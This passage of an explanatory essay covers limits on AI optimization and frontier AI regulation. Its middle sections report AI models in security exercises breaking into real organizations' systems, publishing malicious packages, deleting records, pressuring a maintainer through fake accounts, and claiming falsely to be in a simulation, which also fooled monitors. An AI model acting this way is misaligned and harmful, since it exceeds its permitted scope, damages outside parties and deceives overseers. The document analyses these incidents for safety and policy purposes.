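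Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that even with a perfect goal, training would produce a system that only roughly followed it, because a model has limited size, its training data are incomplete, and developers stop training before it finds the best solution. For example, a program that has learned to recognize insects from photographs of them on leaves may fail when an insect sits on a plain background. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can calculate in advance when more optimization will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues therefore want a firm limit on optimization, which developers could apply by stopping training early or restricting a model's size.

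This is a good argument for caution, but developers cannot use it to work out where to set the limit. Unless they know where the danger begins, they cannot know how large a safety margin to leave. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the system keep learning what people want while it works, so that its goal is no longer fixed. People could then correct some mistakes, provided they noticed them before the damage became permanent.

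### Narrow tasks in real systems

Security testers often give AI models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from a practice computer. The goal looks well bounded because there is one flag and the exercise ends when the model finds it. In 2026, several models went far outside such exercises.

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September.

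| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the real internet early on | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Its practice target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated organizations' systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
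| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Its fictional target shared a name with a real company | Attacked the real company, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort the task | Broke into outside systems |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident from July 25 to 28. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately switched off some safety filters and given the models internet access to test what they could do. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models made 122 attempts at two exercises, and that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, without success.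 According to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, these actions caused no known harm, and it is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people.

### Why narrow tasks did not limit the means

The exercises limited what the models had to find but not how they could look for it. None of the four prompts in Anthropic's incidents listed the systems the model was allowed to access. AISI's testers had not forbidden the models from deceiving people. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that, before the incident, the need for such instructions "was not clear" for models with alignment training, which aims to make them behave well.

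Some of the tasks also had no achievable "good enough" result. AISI had set up its exercises incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and AISI thinks this pushed the models toward more extreme attempts. In Anthropic's tests, the research model's target was gone. A satisficer stops when it succeeds, so its goal offers no protection when success is impossible. Anthropic replayed that model's run with an added instruction that it could quit without penalty if the exercise was broken. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This is strong evidence that the lack of an explicit option to quit contributed to the break-ins, at least for this model.

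Mythos 5 was a harder case. In July, Anthropic had said that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. By September, the company was less confident in this explanation. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time, and they judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified the systems as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. When investigators replayed the incident and interrupted to ask, the model often acknowledged near the start that it might be affecting real systems, but did so much less often after it had committed to a plan.

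Anthropic then made the signs of a real system more obvious. At one key point, the model said the system might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the live internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic calls the two underlying faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and could not trace the bias to a single cause in training.

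A written limit on means helped only briefly. Without a reminder to stay within the exercise, none of the replays of Mythos 5 stopped. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, 90 percent stopped immediately, but when it came three turns earlier, only 40 percent did. This limit was a written instruction, unlike the limits of the disabled bacteria, which scientists built into the organisms themselves.

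Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitors also accepted the model's false claim to be in a simulation. This is a common-cause failure, in which one false belief defeats both the model's judgment and the check on it. However, the filters that Anthropic ships with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely.

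None of these models was a quantilizer, so the incidents do not test Taylor's idea directly. If ordinary security testers would publish a malicious package in one exercise in a million, a quantilizer that ranked whole plans and kept the top 1 percent would publish one in at most one exercise in 10,000. It would usually have failed these exercises, which would have been the right result. But nobody has a reliable list of everything a human tester might do over 30 hours of work, and a system that chose one step at a time would lose much of this protection.

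### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their behavior on a real network could be better or worse. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training had reduced the biased reasoning.

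AISI published its own study of the Mythos 5 case in October. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model's answers often described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. In its October assessment of the British incident, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

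Newer models are not always better behaved. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and from a company studying its own products. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to its staff and records. The models were also tested without the usual safeguards and told to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, but admits that its checks before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

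### The price of a limit and who sets it

Every limit of this kind has a drawback, though some drawbacks are small. Raising SITAlign's minimum for harmlessness made its answers less helpful, and a quantilizer gives up the very best actions to avoid the very worst. But a list of permitted systems takes only a few minutes to write, and permission to quit a broken exercise sacrifices almost nothing, because there was no honest way to finish it.

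When a limit costs money, developers may loosen it because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a company uses a quantilizer for a task in which a disaster would cost $1 billion and ordinary behavior causes a disaster once in a million choices. The expected damage per choice is at most $10,000 with q at 10 percent and at most $100,000 with q at 1 percent. Lowering q from 10 to 1 percent earns the company an extra $20,000 per choice. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its expected costs could rise by up to $90,000 per choice, so it would keep q at 10 percent. If it had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, those costs would rise by at most $9,000, so it would choose 1 percent.

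Competition adds to the pressure to build AI systems that act more independently. Maier and colleagues note that leading companies are trying to build such systems because they promise great economic, scientific and military value. Like the trucking firms that put off fitting speed limiters, each company has reason to wait for the others to act first. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in AI development, partly so that safety research can keep up.

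Somebody also has to set the limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the 2026 tests, an outside company ran the environment that was mistakenly open to the internet, while AISI had opened its own deliberately. In both cases, the people who wrote the instructions left out limits they later wished they had included. SITAlign lets each user choose a minimum, which respects differences between people, but its designers warn that somebody could use such settings to reinforce a bias or an ideology. With a quantilizer, the choice of whose behavior counts as ordinary matters as much as q. A quantilizer that starts from the habits of reckless traders, with q at 1 percent, could cause up to 100 times as much damage as they do without breaking its guarantee.

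## Rules for frontier AI, 2021 to 2026

In the 2026 security exercises, testers set limits on what AI models could access but left some out. Governments have been trying to set limits for every company that builds frontier models. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. The United States has no comparable federal law. Its government used export controls to force two models off the market in June 2026 and reached a voluntary accord with six companies in September.

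### The EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behavior. "High-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and marking exams, carried heavy duties to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. Most other uses faced few rules or none.

This design assumed that a system had a known purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and the same program could write a poem, rank job applicants or explain a chemical reaction. The European Parliament and the member states therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace its binding duties with codes of conduct. France and Germany both had promising AI start-ups, so economic interest played a part here as well as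 ignorance.

All makers of general-purpose models now have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
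| August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of new general-purpose models |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, postpones the high-risk duties |
| August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
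| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* places the Omnibus among several government moves that summer, including two American executive actions that favored voluntary measures. The new dates are from *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission's main reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives had also asked for a two-year pause. The EU took about 40 months to turn the original proposal into law and eight months to postpone part of that law.

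### What a 16-month delay means

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon, roughly the best METR found for public models, would grow about 22-fold in 16 months (2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22), to nearly 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

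The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR put the horizon at about one hour in March 2025. It grew to 27 hours over the next 20 months, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months, although the tasks changed over that period.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate of November 2026 | 10-fold | 22-fold |
| 4.2 months | One hour to 27 hours in 20 months | 7-fold | 14-fold |
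| 7 months | METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 | 3-fold | 5-fold |

Measurements of long tasks are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. The upper limit for one leading model's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. A 50 percent success rate is also too unreliable for many jobs. However, the blogger foxphilip points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the trend is still exponential at 80 percent reliability, though the horizons are shorter.

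The length of the tasks a model can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. A model that can plan a cyberattack that would take a person an hour to plan may do far more harm than one that can do a month of a person's bookkeeping. Harm also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

The figure of 22 also does not measure how much protection Europeans lost. The postponed duties cover uses such as hiring, where a program that unfairly rejects women does the same harm whether its horizon is one hour or a hundred. The delay did not apply to the duties for the most capable general-purpose models. A rule that starts on time can still fail if it lacks usable standards, as the steamboat law of 1838 did when it required inspections but did not specify what to check. The calculation does show that a legislator who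 learned about AI when the high-risk duties were originally due may be badly out of date by the time those duties begin.

### How compute thresholds age

Lawmakers need a way to decide which models are powerful enough for the strictest rules. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, while a model with half as many parameters trained on the same data would be below it.

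The advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can work out before training whether a model will exceed it. But as computers get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, up from one publicly known model in early 2023.

The threshold also misses capable models that need less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model built two years later could match one at the legal limit with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^24 operations. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributes many recent gains to further training of existing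 models and to letting them reason for longer when they answer. A count of training operations does not include that extra reasoning.

The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's. It finds that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, which makes it hard to replace compute thresholds with tests of ability.

The United States chose tests of ability anyway. An executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials can update these tests without changing the law, but companies cannot calculate the results in advance and the public cannot check them.

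### Rules designed to change

The AI Act gives regulators several ways to keep up with the technology. The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and the Commission can replace it without reopening the act. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

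Companies also have their own safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These can change faster than other rules, and they can become weaker. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

California made such frameworks enforceable with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They can change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

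| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same developers as in California |
| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
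| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Means of updating | Delegated acts and new codes | Yearly advice from a state agency on the definitions | A new state office that reports every year |

For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent is $600 million, while a fine of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. The American laws therefore depend much more on publicity and on protecting employees who report problems.

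In December 2025, President Trump signed an order meant to keep states from passing their own AI laws, but Axios' *AI+ Government* found that state lawmakers in both parties had no plans to stop. Several Senate Democrats backed a bill to block funding for the order.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

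| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways | A plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | A team by December 31, 2026 |
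| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | An auditor hired by December 31, 2026; no date for the results |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems get fixed | The companies will "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

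The accord has some strengths. Outside auditors may notice faults that staff have stopped seeing, and a board committee can act when executives will not. Such a committee matters because OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The first deadlines also come only 93 days after the signing, which is quick for a government program.

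But each company hires its own auditor, the same conflict of interest that undermined the steamboat inspectors of 1838. The AI companies could instead pay into a shared fund and let somebody else assign the auditors, as in the remedy of 1852. Oddly, the auditors must also be in place a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to check, which the companies write themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can decide how much oversight they will have.

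The layers depend on one another. The team, the auditor and the directors mostly rely on what the internal controls record. If each of the four layers missed one serious fault in ten and they failed independently, all four would miss one in 10,000. But if one serious fault in 20 leaves no trace in the records, all four will miss at least one in 20, which is 500 times as many. This can happen when monitors are deceived, as when Anthropic's own monitors accepted a model's false claim that it was in a simulation. An auditor who ran separate tests on the model would be a more independent check than one who read the company's reports. But a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could still pass both the company's tests and the auditor's.

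Enforcement is even weaker. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". A public promise can still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force. But it would be hard to prove that a company deceived anyone by stating an "aim" to hold a meeting.

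An earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) records that seven companies promised the Biden administration internal and external security testing, partly by independent experts. Three years later, four of the seven promised outside checks again. Two others, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the new accord.

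Supporters see the accord as a sensible start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the voluntary commitments in many ways a positive step toward an industry standard but thinks they leave some questions open. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

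The government tried to get better information about accidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, warning companies that it would not tolerate late notification. One of its leaders is to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 but did not discuss new rules there. It has until about February 12 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The legal research group LawAI wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate, because it considers the companies' voluntary reports insufficient.

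### Export controls as an off switch

The executive order of June 2 let developers voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it as too much of a burden on innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

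Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted access to two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and told the company to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

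Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. It also argued that no developer could block every workaround, so it combined safeguards that make broad ones hard to find with monitoring to catch those that work. In its view, withdrawing a model over one narrow gap would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company.

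The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as hoping that this would not become "the long-term default". The government approved a wider release in July.

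The episode proved that the American government could act within days and without a new law. Whether it acted well is much less clear. Nobody outside the government has seen the full evidence, so it is not publicly known whether the shutdown prevented an attack. The administration's relations with Anthropic were also bad. In February, the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute had influenced the June order.

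The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order and the shutdown together left the program voluntary "in name only". The liberal research group accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it objects to the secrecy, since the government finished the program's rules in August and did not publish them. Officials could, for example, secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered.

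Critics on the right have made similar complaints. The James Madison Institute, a conservative group in Florida, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including limits on what a model may output. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic of the June order complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration. A company that cannot learn the rules is in danger of domination, because it has to keep officials happy even when they do not interfere.

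The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to join a voluntary program, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that a store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The government may also lack the staff for the program. The Brennan Center reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, one of three bodies responsible for setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff.

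### Pending bills and the European response

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the September signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some members of Congress want binding rules. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency has "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong".

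*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
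| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase, on top of any growth in the months needed to pass the act.

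The EU already has a law on AI, and the agent incidents of 2026 are its first serious test. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies may have a good legal defense. The act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption applies. But the same clause does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a test that accidentally reached real companies might or might not count as that. The exemption also looks weaker for models that were already on sale. All the incidents described earlier happened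 before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, although the duties already applied.

If the exemption does cover them, lawmakers regulated the sale of models but not an earlier stage at which the models could already do harm. Regulating only sales made sense for ordinary products, which cannot break into another company's computers from a laboratory.

### Competition, liability and insurance

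AI companies have strong reasons to keep developing their technology. On the day of the accord, OpenAI introduced products that work more independently, and reports put the company's possible value at about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic aimed for a valuation of more than $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus, which also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An accident at one AI company may even win customers for its rivals, whereas the reactor owners behind INPO feared that one accident would close every plant.

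The industry also has political influence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. In a September poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The donations do not prove that money shaped the pact, and AI executives proposed shared standards to G7 leaders at a June summit. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them.

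Liability could change these incentives by making companies pay for harm, but it works badly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but save the company only $50 million, so the company would not buy it.

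As a remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the company avoids paying for $900 million of expected damage a year. If a smaller accident with the same cause happens on average once every two years, an extra $1.8 billion per accident would cover that amount. If the safeguard halved the frequency of these accidents too, it would save the company $500 million a year, and the company would buy it. However, it is difficult to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. American courts also limit punitive damages, so legislatures would probably have to change the law.

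Weil also suggests compulsory insurance, which might lead insurers to inspect AI companies as Hartford inspected boilers. But Hartford had records of boiler explosions, and nobody has comparable records for frontier AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Without a government backstop, insurance may therefore cover ordinary accidents but not the largest ones.

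In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped people sue over harm from AI. But a separate directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold after December 9, 2026. Victims will not have to prove negligence. The directive protects only individuals, so if an AI agent entered a business's systems, the business would need another legal basis for its claim.

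### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow AI development together also risk being sued. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

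American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. But the subscribers must show an agreement, and rivals do not break the law just by saying similar things in public. A signed pact to delay new models would be legally much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, holding that competitors could not defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

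Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, which could also shelter price-fixing, but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

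### Too late or too early

People who think regulation lags dangerously behind AI can point to the incidents of 2026. Models entered real organizations' systems before any American federal law required their makers to test them or report such breaches. The public learned of the breaches largely because the companies disclosed them. A less open company might have kept quiet, and a more capable model might have done irreparable damage. On this view, even a crude rule is worth having early, since legislators can improve it later.

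People who fear premature rules reply that nobody yet knows which rules work. The AI Act was partly out of date 19 months after it was proposed, and its compute threshold has quickly become dated. RANE warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own. Dickinson argues that costly rules may also protect the largest developers from smaller competitors. This objection is weaker against duties to report incidents, which are inexpensive and would produce the evidence needed to write better rules.

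Critics of state power worry instead that governments will be too quick to use the powers they already have. Axios called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" because they shaped the industry without clear rules. Passing laws too slowly can lead to such interventions, because officials who face an emergency without a suitable law will use one that Congress wrote for another purpose.

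The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, review by judges and possibly a vote to overturn them. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of June 12, but within days it would have had to show a judge its evidence, and independent experts could have checked Anthropic's claim that other models found the same flaws.
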